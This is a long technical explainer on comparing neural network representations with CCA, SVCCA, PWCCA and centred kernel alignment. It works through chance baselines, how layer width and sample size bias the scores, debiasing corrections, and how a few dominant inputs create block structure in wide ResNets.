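Whitening also removes the effect of any invertible linear map, meaning any mixing, stretching or rotation of the coordinates that one could undo. A tutorial for the method's code, notebook.community's *001 Introduction*, demonstrates this by multiplying a table of 100 random coordinates by a random matrix. CCA gives the original and the product a similarity of 1.0000. (The same tutorial also compares two unrelated random tables, which score 0.2074.)

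There is a good argument for CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps. The next layer of a network usually begins by multiplying the activations by a weight matrix, so a network whose activations have been mixed by such a map can behave identically if its next weights undo the mixing. An unpenalised linear probe can also draw exactly the same boundaries before and after the map. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced CCA to the study of neural networks partly because it can compare architectures whose neurons have no natural correspondence.

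Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that CCA ignores the variance along each direction, even though that variance carries information. Gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first, and networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions. But if two networks agree only on their highest-variance directions, CCA gives them the same score as two networks that agree only on the same number of their lowest-variance directions.

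### The chance baseline

Each whitened column is a list of n numbers that average zero, so it can point in n − 1 independent directions. The columns of the second table span d₂ of these. If the inputs of one table are shuffled, a column of the first table has on average a share d₂/(n − 1) of its squared length inside that span. Adding this up over d₁ columns gives d₁d₂/(n − 1), which is the expected sum of the squared canonical correlations. Dividing by their number, the smaller of d₁ and d₂, gives the chance baseline:

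average of ρ² = max(d₁, d₂)/(n − 1)

The formula requires each layer to have at most n − 1 columns, none of them redundant. It holds for any distribution of activations. It does not depend on effective dimension, because whitening gives all directions the same variance.

Some correlations must also be exactly 1 when d₁ + d₂ is greater than n − 1. The two sets of columns then share at least d₁ + d₂ − (n − 1) directions, just as two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space share at least a line. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) notes that this happens whatever the true relationship between the variables, which makes the largest correlations useless. The smaller ones may still contain some information.

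For example, if we swap the activations of "Paris is in Spain" and "Rome is in Spain" in one copy of the small four-sentence table and compare it with the original, one correlation is still 1 because the truth column is unchanged, while the other falls to 0. Because each table has two columns and only three directions are available, every possible shuffle leaves at least one perfect correlation. The average score over all 24 shuffles is 2/3, as the formula predicts.

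The next table gives the baseline for 5,001 inputs, and the number of inputs that would bring it down to 0.05.

| Widths compared | Average ρ² by chance | Guaranteed perfect correlations | Inputs for a baseline of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 and 768 | 0.15 | 0 | 15,361 |
| 768 and 4,096 | 0.82 | 0 | 81,921 |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | 0.82 | 3,192 | 81,921 |
| 5,120 and 5,120 | 1.00 | 5,000 (all) | 102,401 |

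The average unsquared correlation between independent layers is about 0.34 at width 768 and 0.86 at width 4,096. The wider pair therefore looks far more alike with or without squaring.

The second row matters for study design because the wider layer alone sets the baseline. If a study compares models only with others of the same size, the baseline rises with size. If it compares every model with the largest one, the baseline stays constant but may be so high that it leaves little room for real differences.

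Using more inputs solves the problem. According to *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a review of the theory, errors in the estimated correlations shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, when the layer widths stay fixed. But if a study uses the same few thousand inputs for every model, the errors are larger for wider models. When the layers are unrelated, these errors always make the estimated correlations too high.

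### When the layer is as wide as the dataset

Replacing CCA's average with some other formula does not help if the layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for every measure that ignores invertible linear maps. Suppose X and Y are two n × d tables whose n rows are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ n, and Z is any third table. If a score s is unchanged by every invertible linear map of its first table, then

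s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

The proof constructs a map that turns X into Y. Because the rows of X are linearly independent, we can add d − n rows to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same for Y to get Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. Applying A cannot change the score, so X and Y have the same similarity to Z, even if X comes from a trained network and Y is random noise.

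The theorem doesn't cover layers with fewer neurons than the dataset has examples. In these layers the score can contain real information, but the chance baseline still rises with width, so a study's conclusions can be badly wrong even when its layers are well below that threshold.

### Keeping only the strongest directions

SVCCA, the variant that Raghu and colleagues proposed, adds a step before CCA. It finds the principal components of each layer, keeps enough of the strongest to explain 99% of the variance, and drops the rest as noise. They had reason to think that few directions matter, because keeping only the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest in one 512-neuron layer left the network almost as accurate as before.

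The chance baseline now depends on how many directions are kept. With a fixed variance threshold, this number can still grow with width, as Lee and colleagues found in language models.

How much it grows depends on how quickly the variances fall off. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) describes the variance of the k-th strongest direction in feed-forward layers as proportional to k^(−α). The top tenth of the directions holds over 90% of the variance when α is 1.5 or more, but reaching 90% takes more than half of the directions when α is about 0.8. Activations in models such as LLaMA typically have an α between 1.1 and 1.3.

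The table below shows the calculated number of directions that a 99% threshold keeps under such power laws, with the resulting chance baseline for 5,001 inputs in brackets.

| Threshold | Width 768 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of variance, α = 2 | 56 (0.01) | 60 (0.01) |
| 99% of variance, α = 1.2 | about 660 (0.13) | about 3,200 (0.64) |
| 99% of summed singular values, α = 2 | about 710 (0.14) | about 3,750 (0.75) |

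With a steep decline, SVCCA removes the effect of width almost completely. With a decline like LLaMA's, it removes little. (In a real sample, the weakest directions of the wide layer would look even weaker than they are, so the threshold would keep fewer of them.)

The last row uses the formula in the appendix to Raghu and colleagues' paper, which applies the threshold to the sum of the singular values. Singular values are proportional to standard deviations rather than variances, so weak directions make up more of the sum and the threshold keeps far more of them. Two studies that both report "SVCCA at 99%" could therefore have very different baselines.

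Keeping the same number of directions in every model avoids the problem. Gröger and colleagues project every layer onto a fixed low-dimensional subspace before applying CCA, and the resulting SVCCA score for independent data hardly changes with width. However, the same number of directions may cover most of the variance in one model and much less in another.

Choosing how many directions to keep is also difficult, because the strongest directions may not be the shared ones, and nobody knows the right number for a real network in advance. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) simulates two datasets, each with three components that correlate with the other dataset and two stronger ones that don't. Finding the shared components requires keeping all five, and keeping more than five makes every estimated correlation too high.

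### Weighting the correlations

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, took a different approach. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original activations. The weight of the i-th correlation is

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

where hᵢ is the whitened direction that CCA found in the first layer and xⱼ is that layer's j-th original coordinate. In a test with 200 artificial coordinates and 2,000 inputs, the plain average fell sharply as the number of shared directions fell and noise took their place, while the weighted average changed little.

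Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the correlations and the inner products in the weights turns PWCCA into linear regression. The score becomes the share of the first layer's variance that a regression on the second layer explains. A regression on d₂ unrelated columns explains d₂/(n − 1) of the variance on average, however that variance is distributed. If the second layer is the wider one, this chance baseline is the same as CCA's, so the weighting does not lower it. In experiments with independent data, Gröger and colleagues found that PWCCA approaches its maximum once the width reaches the number of inputs.

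The weighting does correct a different error. The two invented layers from earlier each have 30 strong directions, which hold 91% of the variance, and 1,000 or 4,000 weak ones. Suppose two networks share the strong directions exactly and have unrelated weak ones.

| Score | Inputs | 1,000 weak directions | 4,000 weak directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, average ρ² | unlimited | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| CCA, average ρ² | 5,001 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
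| PWCCA, squared version | unlimited | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| PWCCA, squared version | 5,001 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With unlimited inputs, CCA makes the wider networks look less alike, because their unrelated weak directions outnumber the shared ones by more. With 5,001 inputs, it makes them look much more alike. PWCCA is correct with unlimited inputs and nearly correct with 5,001, but only because the networks really do share their strong directions, so chance correlations can add little to the score. They could add much more if the networks were unrelated.

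Kornblith and colleagues tested whether these measures can match corresponding layers across ten small convolutional networks trained from different random starting weights. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another network. Plain CCA found the corresponding layer 1.4% of the time, or 10.6% with squared correlations. SVCCA found it 9.9% of the time, or 15.1% with squared correlations, and PWCCA 11.1%. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which they propose as the replacement, found it 99.3% of the time. SVCCA performed poorly at every variance threshold tested.

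Chance correlations probably explain why the widest layers look similar to every other layer. If every channel at every image position counts as a coordinate, the first layers of these networks have 16,384 coordinates and the last pooling layer has 64. With the 50,000 training images, comparing any layer with one of those first layers gives a chance baseline of 0.33, while comparing the pooling layers of two networks gives a baseline of 0.001.

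CCA did much better on transformers, where all layers have the same width and Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens as inputs. Depending on where in the layer they read the activations, the squared version found the corresponding layer 88% to 95% of the time, and linear CKA found it 74% to 96% of the time. With equal widths, the baseline is the same for every pair, so it cannot change which pair scores highest.

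### Do wider networks converge to more similar solutions?

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to test the idea that large networks learn well because they are more likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. If so, separately trained large networks should be more alike than separately trained small ones. They trained groups of five convolutional networks at 13 sizes to classify images from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. To vary the size, they multiplied every layer's width by the same factor, from 0.25 to 7, so the last layer had between 128 and 3,584 filters.

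The PWCCA distance, or one minus the PWCCA similarity, fell from about 0.47 between the narrowest networks to about 0.28 between the widest.

Chance could have produced a drop this large. For independent layers and all 50,000 training images, the average canonical correlation is about 0.04 with 128 coordinates and 0.23 with 3,584. The distance would therefore fall by 0.19, as much as Morcos and colleagues observed, even though the layers have nothing in common. They used training images but do not state how many, and the effect would be larger with fewer images.

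How Morcos and colleagues handled image positions also matters. A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions, and Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to arrange the outputs in a table. One treats every position as a separate input, which multiplies the number of rows, although neighbouring positions are far from independent. The other treats every position as a separate coordinate. With about 16 positions, the widest last layer would have about 57,000 coordinates, more than the number of training images, so every canonical correlation would be 1. Morcos and colleagues instead averaged each filter's output over all positions, so that each filter supplied one coordinate.

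They also controlled for width by drawing a random sample of 128 filters from the last layer of every network. All comparisons were then between layers of 128 coordinates, so the chance baseline was the same for narrow and wide networks. With all 50,000 images, that baseline would be a similarity of about 0.04. Chance correlations therefore cannot explain the trend.

Morcos and colleagues point out that the sampling may even hide some of the similarity between wide networks. Suppose two wide layers hold the same 500 features, each spread across all 3,584 filters. Two random samples of 128 filters would capture different parts of this 500-dimensional space, and their average ρ² would be only 128/500, or about 0.26, although the full layers are equivalent.

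A second control compared networks before training. Their distance fell from about 0.67 to 0.63 and stopped falling at around 1,000 filters. Architecture alone therefore produces a drop of 0.04, about a fifth of the drop after training. The untrained networks' similarity of 0.33 at the narrowest size already includes chance correlations, so chance correlations cannot contribute more than 0.33 to the similarity at any size.

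The finding therefore holds despite the objection about width, but it covers only the last layer of small image classifiers and doesn't show what the wider networks share. Across pairs of networks, distance and test accuracy correlated at −0.96, so more similar networks tended to be more accurate. They may be alike because they separate the same ten classes more cleanly, rather than because they detect the same features. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10 shared only about ten dimensions, one for each class, in the layer just before the output.

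Kornblith and colleagues repeated the width experiment with CKA on test images and again found that wider networks were more alike. Similarity levelled off at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones. The chance baseline depends on the number of coordinates, and early convolutional layers have the most, so a rising baseline would not obviously produce that order.

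## How much of a CKA score is chance, and does that share grow with size?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) skips the whitening step that makes CCA weight every direction equally. It compares the similarities between inputs in one layer with those in the other, and directions with little variance hardly affect these similarities. CKA also gives unrelated layers a score above zero, but how far above depends on their effective dimension, so width matters only as far as it raises that dimension.

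### Comparing two tables of similarities

Subtract each column's average from a representation. Then, for every pair of rows, multiply the matching coordinates and add up the products. The result is an n × n table called the centred Gram matrix, K. An entry is positive if two inputs differ from the average in similar ways and negative if they differ in opposite ways. The diagonal compares each input with itself, so it holds squared distances from the average and is never negative. With L as the same matrix for the second network, linear CKA is

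CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all n² entries. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a nonlinear similarity between rows, which gave similar results in most of their experiments.

This is the Gram matrix of the small network from the first section:

| | Paris–France | Paris–Spain | Rome–Italy | Rome–Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris–France | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| Paris–Spain | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
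| Rome–Italy | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rome–Spain | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

The squares of the Gram matrix's entries add up to 272. The large network has the same Gram matrix despite its extra column, so the CKA of the two networks is 272/272 = 1.

The copy from the previous section swaps the activations of the two sentences about Spain. When we compare it with the small table, the products of matching entries add up to only 16, and CKA is 16/272, or about 0.06, whereas the average canonical correlation was 0.5. The two tables still share the truth coordinate, but it accounts for only a fifth of the variance, so CKA gives it little weight. Kornblith and colleagues show that, in general, CKA weights the agreement between two principal components by the product of their variances.

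### The exact chance baseline

Across the 24 possible orders of the four sentences, the CKA score is 1, 0.94, 0.47, 0.24 or 0.06. The score of 0.24 occurs eight times and each of the others four times, so the average is 0.49. A score of 0.49 on four inputs is therefore no evidence that two networks have anything in common.

Averaging the shuffled Gram matrix over all 24 orders shows where the 0.49 comes from. Every diagonal entry of the average is 5 and every other entry is −5/3, so the average contains no information about which sentences resemble each other. But its diagonal is still positive, as is the diagonal of K, and together they contribute 100 to the sum of products. The other entries contribute 33.3, which gives 133.3/272 = 0.49. With more inputs, nearly all of the chance score comes from the diagonal.

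The same calculation works for any two layers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the result in terms of the participation ratios PR₁ and PR₂:

chance baseline = √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1)

The formula is exact for every dataset, as long as both participation ratios are computed from the same n inputs as the CKA score. Statisticians have known it for decades as a result about the RV coefficient, an older statistic identical to linear CKA.

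The next table applies it to pairs of layers with 1,024 inputs. In the first two rows, the coordinates are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. The last column gives the approximate score if the true CKA (the value with unlimited inputs) is 0.5.

| Both layers | Measured PR | Chance CKA | Score if true CKA is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 768, equal variance | 439 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Width 4,096, equal variance | 819 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
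| Width 768, PR of 30 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Width 4,096, PR of 30 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Widening the layers from 768 to 4,096 coordinates nearly doubles the chance CKA score if variance is spread evenly, but doesn't change it if the participation ratio stays at 30. The same widening raises the chance baseline of the average squared canonical correlation from 0.75 to 1, whatever the participation ratio.

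The last column uses a simple approximation. If both layers have a true participation ratio of p and all inputs are about equally far from the average, a true CKA of c becomes (c + p/n)/(1 + p/n). Chance therefore adds less to a high score than to a low one. In the widest equal-variance layers, true values from 0 to 1 become scores from 0.8 to 1, so a real difference between two pairs of models could almost disappear.

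### Does the bias grow as d/n?

The chance baseline is about p/(n + p), where n is the number of inputs and p is the layer's true participation ratio. In a layer with equal variance in every direction, p equals the number of coordinates, d. The measured participation ratio of such a layer is about nd/(n + d), so its baseline is about d/(n + d). This is close to d/n, the ratio usually used to describe this bias, when there are many more inputs than coordinates.

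For layers of width 4,096, lowering the baseline to 0.05 takes about 78,000 inputs if variance is equal in every direction, but only about 570 if the participation ratio is 30.

Whether chance favours larger models therefore depends on whether their effective dimension is higher. In Guda's measurements on 224 prompts, it was not. The participation ratios of 40 for Llama 8B and 36 for Llama 70B correspond to baselines of 0.18 and 0.16, and the two narrowest models would have the highest baselines, 0.22 and 0.29. (A dominant outlier would lower the baseline at any width.)

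Shi and colleagues found that the chance baseline grows with model size in some comparisons. They compared language models from four families with 17 vision models on 1,024 image-caption pairs, and took the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. For each pair of models, they also computed a high quantile of the scores from shuffled inputs, which closely follows the largest chance baseline of any layer pair. In the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the actual score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the quantile by 0.0063, so chance could account for roughly a quarter of the trend. In BLOOMZ, LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, the largest baseline rose at least as fast as the score.

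These results are compatible with Guda's. A search over layers includes the layer with the highest effective dimension, and that maximum may grow with model size even if a typical layer's effective dimension does not. Guda also removed the strongest directions first, whereas Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values and rescaled every row to the same length. No general rule about width can replace measuring the participation ratio of the layers a study compares.

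### Random and shuffled brain data

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tests how CKA behaves on unrelated data. It compares a table of random numbers, with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, to other random tables with the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. CKA rises steadily with the number of columns. An approximation the paper takes from earlier work gives about 0.07 for the narrowest table, 0.50 for one with 1,024 columns and 0.71 for the widest. The score would approach 1 only if both tables had far more columns than rows (inputs).

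Murphy and colleagues then compared two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at the same images. The recordings used functional MRI for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) for 1,854. They computed CKA with the images correctly matched, with the brain data shuffled, and with random numbers in place of the brain data.

Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for matched MRI data than for shuffled data, and for MEG the two did not differ. It also rose from layer to layer in both networks, even for shuffled data. Without the shuffled control, a researcher could easily have mistaken this rise for a finding about the brain. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data, slightly positive for matched MRI data and zero for MEG. Only debiased CKA reproduced the known pattern that early visual areas resemble early network layers and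 later areas resemble later ones.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly detects a general structure that all brain responses to images share. A simpler explanation is that shuffling the rows of a table leaves its participation ratio unchanged, so the score falls only to the exact baseline. The baseline also explains why random numbers scored differently from shuffled brain data, even when Murphy and colleagues gave each column the mean and standard deviation of a real measurement. The real measurements correlate with each other and the random ones did not, so the random table had a higher participation ratio.

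The size of a brain area affects chance CKA in the same way as the width of a layer. In these recordings, the primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points on average, and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere had 112. If both contained only independent noise of equal variance, the visual cortex would score about twice as high as the face-selective area against any network layer.

### The debiased estimator, term by term

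Since most of the chance score comes from the diagonal, the obvious remedy is to remove it. The standard estimator does this and also adjusts the centring. Let K and L now be the Gram matrices before centring, with zeros on the diagonal. Let rᵢ and sᵢ be the sums of their rows, and R and S the sums of all their entries. The debiased estimate of how well the two matrices agree is

H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2/(n − 2) × Σ rᵢsᵢ + RS/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

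The first term multiplies the two networks' similarities for each pair of different inputs. The other two terms centre these similarities. An input that is similar to every other input in both networks would raise the first term even if the networks didn't agree on which particular pairs are most similar, so the second term subtracts this effect. That subtraction removes the overall average similarity twice, so the third term adds it back once.

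Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain the estimator's denominators in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. An average over products is unbiased if no product uses the same input twice. Written this way, the formula has three parts, which average over all sets of two, three and four different inputs respectively, so the estimator needs at least four inputs.

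Debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). When the small network is compared with itself, the three terms of H are 172, −100 and 66.7, and their sum divided by 4 is 34.7. When it is compared with the copy that has the two Spain sentences swapped, the terms are −84, −100 and 66.7, and the same calculation gives −29.3. Debiased CKA is then −29.3/34.7, or −0.85.

The table lists every possible result of shuffling the four sentences. A shuffled copy still has one strong and one weak coordinate, but each may separate the sentences by city, by truth or by the mixed property "a truth about Paris or a falsehood about Rome".

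| Strong coordinate separates by | Weak coordinate separates by | CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Truth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City | Mixed property | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Truth | City | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| Truth | Mixed property | 0.24 | −0.50 |
| Mixed property | City | 0.24 | −0.50 |
| Mixed property | Truth | 0.06 | −0.85 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.00 |

Debiasing makes the average chance score zero, but individual scores on four inputs still vary widely. Shi and colleagues prove that the average squared score after shuffling is exactly 2/(n(n − 3)), where n is the number of inputs. A typical chance score is therefore about 0.7 in magnitude for four inputs but only 0.0014 for 1,024. Neither width nor effective dimension affects this value. Computing debiased CKA takes no more work than computing ordinary CKA.

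The guarantee covers only unrelated layers. When two layers are related, debiased CKA can still be slightly off on average, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. This error is usually small with a thousand or more inputs.

### When the neurons are a sample

Debiased CKA has another bias, which pushes in the opposite direction. The correction above deals with having a limited sample of inputs. Neuroscientists also have a limited sample of neurons, since their electrodes reach only a small part of a brain area. Chun and colleagues calculate that, if each neuron has the same variance, debiased CKA is on average about

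true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂))

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons and γ₁ and γ₂ the participation ratios of the full populations. The estimate is always too low, and more so for populations with a high effective dimension. The cause is in the denominator of CKA, which compares a set of neurons with itself. There each neuron also meets itself, and this inflates the result just as the diagonal of the Gram matrix does.

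Suppose two researchers each record a different random set of neurons from the same population. The true CKA is 1, but this is what they would find on average:

| Neurons in each set | Debiased CKA, population PR of 40 | Debiased CKA, population PR of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 1,024 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Chun and colleagues confirmed the effect with recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. They split the electrodes in one area of one animal into two sets, which should agree almost perfectly. Both ordinary and debiased CKA were far below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes. Their estimator, which also leaves out the products that use the same neuron twice, stayed close to 1 even for small sets. Its scores between the two animals were about 0.6 for the early visual area V1, 0.45 for V4 and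 0.3 for the later area IT.

They also dispute Murphy and colleagues' claim that debiasing removes the dependence on the number of coordinates. Debiasing removes it for random tables, where the true CKA is zero and the shrinkage in the formula above has no effect. But for related representations, debiased CKA still changes with the number of recorded neurons.

A researcher can record a whole layer of an artificial network, so the score needs no such correction if the question is how similar these two layers are. But the table above also implies that if two networks of the same width each build their neurons as random mixtures of the same features, their CKA will rise with width even though the features never change. Debiasing doesn't remove this increase, because the wider layers really do have more similar distances between inputs. However, the increase doesn't mean that the wider networks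 have more features in common. The effect should be small for language models. With a participation ratio of 40, finite width lowers the score by about 4% at width 896 and by 0.5% at width 8,192.

The bias matters more if a researcher equalises widths by sampling coordinates. Two equivalent layers with a participation ratio of 40 would score about 0.77 on separate samples of 128 coordinates. If the ratio were 400, they would score about 0.24.

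### Do wider networks still look more similar?

Kornblith and colleagues' width experiment is the best-known use of CKA to compare networks of different sizes. They used networks with eight convolutional layers, gave every layer in a network the same number of channels, and varied that number between networks. At each width, they trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers from different random starting weights, then computed ordinary linear CKA between corresponding layers on the 10,000 test images. As width increased, CKA between networks of the same width approached 1, and it did so at smaller widths in the early layers.

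Chance could in principle produce both results. If every image position in each channel counts as a coordinate, a first layer with 16 channels has 16,384 coordinates. If all coordinates had equal variance, the chance baseline on 10,000 images would be 0.62 at 16 channels and 0.96 at 256. In the pooled layer near the output, which has one coordinate per channel, it would be 0.002 at 16 channels and 0.02 at 256. As the number of channels grew, the baseline would approach 1, first in the early layers.

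But variance in such layers is far from equal across directions, since neighbouring positions in an image have similar activations. Chance alone would give a score of 0.9 on 10,000 images only if the participation ratio were about 9,000, which would require nearly every image to have its own direction. Two CIFAR-10 networks shared only about ten dimensions near the output, and a participation ratio of ten there would put the chance baseline at 0.001.

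Kornblith and colleagues' comparisons across widths provide a better test. Under the chance formula, the score between a narrow and a wide network is the geometric mean of the score between two narrow networks and the score between two wide ones. If two narrow networks score 0.6 and two wide ones score 0.96, a narrow and a wide one should score 0.76. Every narrow network should therefore score higher with the widest networks than with others of its own width. The comparisons generally showed the opposite.

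The same test is evidence against the idea that all the networks' neurons are samples from one population of features, because the formula for sampled neurons also predicts a geometric mean. Both effects may contribute to the trend, but neither can explain it alone. The narrow networks seem to have something in common that the wide ones lack, which suggests that width changes what these networks learn.

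Two further controls, on networks of a fixed design, support the view that CKA detects learned structure here. Trained networks were much more similar to each other, even when trained on different sets of images, than to untrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues also computed CKA separately within each of the ten image classes and found values similar to those for all images together, which agreement about the classes alone could not produce. This result also makes a large contribution from chance less likely, because each class has only a tenth of the test images, which should make the chance baseline several times higher.

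One possible reason wider networks are more alike is that they are less affected by noise in their training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate, noisy samples from the same source. They measured alignment by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which inputs are close to it in the other, rather than with CKA. In every setting they tried, alignment rose with the signal-to-noise ratio. As the amount of training data grew, however, alignment fell to a minimum and then rose again. The minimum was near the point where the network can only just fit all its training examples, which is also where test error peaks in double descent.

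For two-layer linear networks, they derive the correlation between what two networks learn. When the signal has five times the variance of the noise, the correlation is 0.42 with 0.7 training examples per input dimension, zero with one, and 0.83 with two. They find a similar but shallower dip in small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and replacing some training labels with random ones reduced alignment.

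If the dip in alignment depends on the ratio of training examples to weights, widening a network on a fixed dataset should produce the same dip. The networks in the width experiment have about as many weights as training images at around 30 channels, so alignment would rise as they grow beyond that. However, Umar and Laio varied the data rather than the width, and their networks were exposed to different noise, while Kornblith and colleagues trained all of theirs on the same images and labels. Umar and Laio's results also give a reason not to treat similarity as a measure of quality, since some of their networks had the same test error but clearly different degrees of alignment.

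## Can a few inputs or coordinates decide what CKA says about a large model?

Debiased CKA corrects for the score that unrelated layers reach by chance, but a handful of unusual inputs can still determine the result. An input far from the average has very large entries in the Gram matrix, and these can outweigh all the others. In several experiments, large networks had such inputs and small ones did not, so these inputs can create or hide a difference between model sizes.

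### Adding one or two extreme inputs

The small four-sentence table has a CKA of 0.06 with the copy in which the two sentences about Spain have swapped activations. If both networks are given a fifth input, such as a row of punctuation marks, and a third coordinate that equals 10 for this input and 0 for the sentences, CKA rises to 0.96, although the networks disagree about the sentences as much as before. The new input is about four and a half times as far from the centre of the sentences as any sentence is. It adds 6,400 to the sum of products and to each sum of squares, so CKA becomes 6,416/6,672.

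Extreme inputs can also make similar networks look different. If two networks represent the four sentences identically but each has a different extreme input, their CKA is 0.08. The next table adds cases where two extreme inputs lie in the same direction.

| The four sentences | Extreme inputs | CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Spain sentences swapped | none | 0.06 | −0.85 |
| Two Spain sentences swapped | one, the same in both networks | 0.96 | −0.85 |
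| Two Spain sentences swapped | two, the same in both networks | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Identical | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identical | one in each network, not the same | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Identical | two in each network, none the same | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Debiasing works for a single extreme input here because it leaves out the diagonal of the similarity matrix, and this input is similar only to itself. Two extreme inputs in the same direction are also similar to each other, and debiasing keeps that similarity because it is off the diagonal.

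The whole effect comes from one coordinate. If the third coordinate were 10 for every input, centring would remove it and CKA would not change. A coordinate with large values can therefore dominate CKA only if those values vary a lot between inputs.

Collecting more data doesn't help either. Suppose that in each of two networks, 2% of inputs lie in the same direction from the average, five times as far away as a typical input, and the remaining variance has an effective dimension of 40. If the networks agree only on which inputs are extreme, their CKA will be about 0.91 at any sample size.

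### Block structure in large image networks

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets to classify images. ResNets are convolutional networks in which groups of layers add their output to a running total. On CIFAR-10, they varied depth from 14 to 164 layers and width from one to ten times the standard, and trained each design ten times. They computed debiased CKA between every pair of layers within each network and found a striking difference between small and large networks.

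In the wide and deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers had CKA scores close to 1 with each other. Nguyen and colleagues call this the block structure. Small networks did not have it when trained on the full dataset, but narrower networks developed it when trained on less data. The block structure therefore seems to depend on a network's capacity relative to its training set.

In large networks, the blocks were also highly dissimilar between training runs of the same design. Corresponding layers outside the blocks were similar from one run to another, as were corresponding layers in small networks.

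Within a block, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. When one component dominates like this, CKA is close to the squared correlation between the first components of the two layers being compared. Removing that component from the activations nearly eliminated the block.

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) looked at which images produced this component. Most test images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another run of the same design. In a network trained on images of tissue samples, they had clear pink backgrounds.

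To check that colour was responsible, they filled a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. These solid images produced even larger activations than the originals. The network with a blue preference responded strongly to solid blue and much less to solid white, and the other network did the reverse.

They also recomputed CKA without the dominant images. Leaving out the top 10% removed the block in all three runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. In a batch of 128 images, they counted 14 dominant images for a wide network but only 2 for a deep one. The calculation above shows how so few images can produce a CKA near 1.

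### What remains of the difference

A small group of images produces most of the high CKA within a block, so the high CKA does not show that the layers represent the other images in the same way. But other evidence suggests that these layers are partly redundant. Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer and found that accuracy barely rose inside a block, whereas it rose steadily through networks without one. In networks with a block, unlike those without, they could also delete parts of the middle stage with little loss of accuracy.

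The dissimilarity between training runs is weaker evidence that large networks learn different features. Two runs could detect the same objects and still have a low CKA because one responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white. Large networks can also be just as accurate without this behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first component held more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the block, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, from 94.4% to 94.5% for the 164-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 75.2% for a 224-layer network on CIFAR-100. CKA between runs also rose, though the penalty may have changed the features as well as the score.

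Dominant images may also explain an apparent conflict with the width experiments in the previous two sections, where wider networks were more alike across runs. Those networks were much shallower and may not have had dominant images. If so, CKA between runs could rise with width until dominant images appear, and then fall.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared networks' predictions, without using CKA. They trained 100 wide and 100 deep networks whose average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was statistically indistinguishable. The two groups made different errors on individual images, and the differences were much larger than those between two groups of deep networks. On ImageNet, a larger image dataset, accuracy differed significantly for 419 of the 1,000 classes, when chance alone would produce about 50. But the differences were small. Wide networks were 0.3 percentage points more accurate on buildings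 and landscapes, and deep ones were 0.3 points more accurate on consumer goods. This is good evidence that a network's shape affects what it learns, but it compares wide networks with deep ones rather than small networks with large ones.

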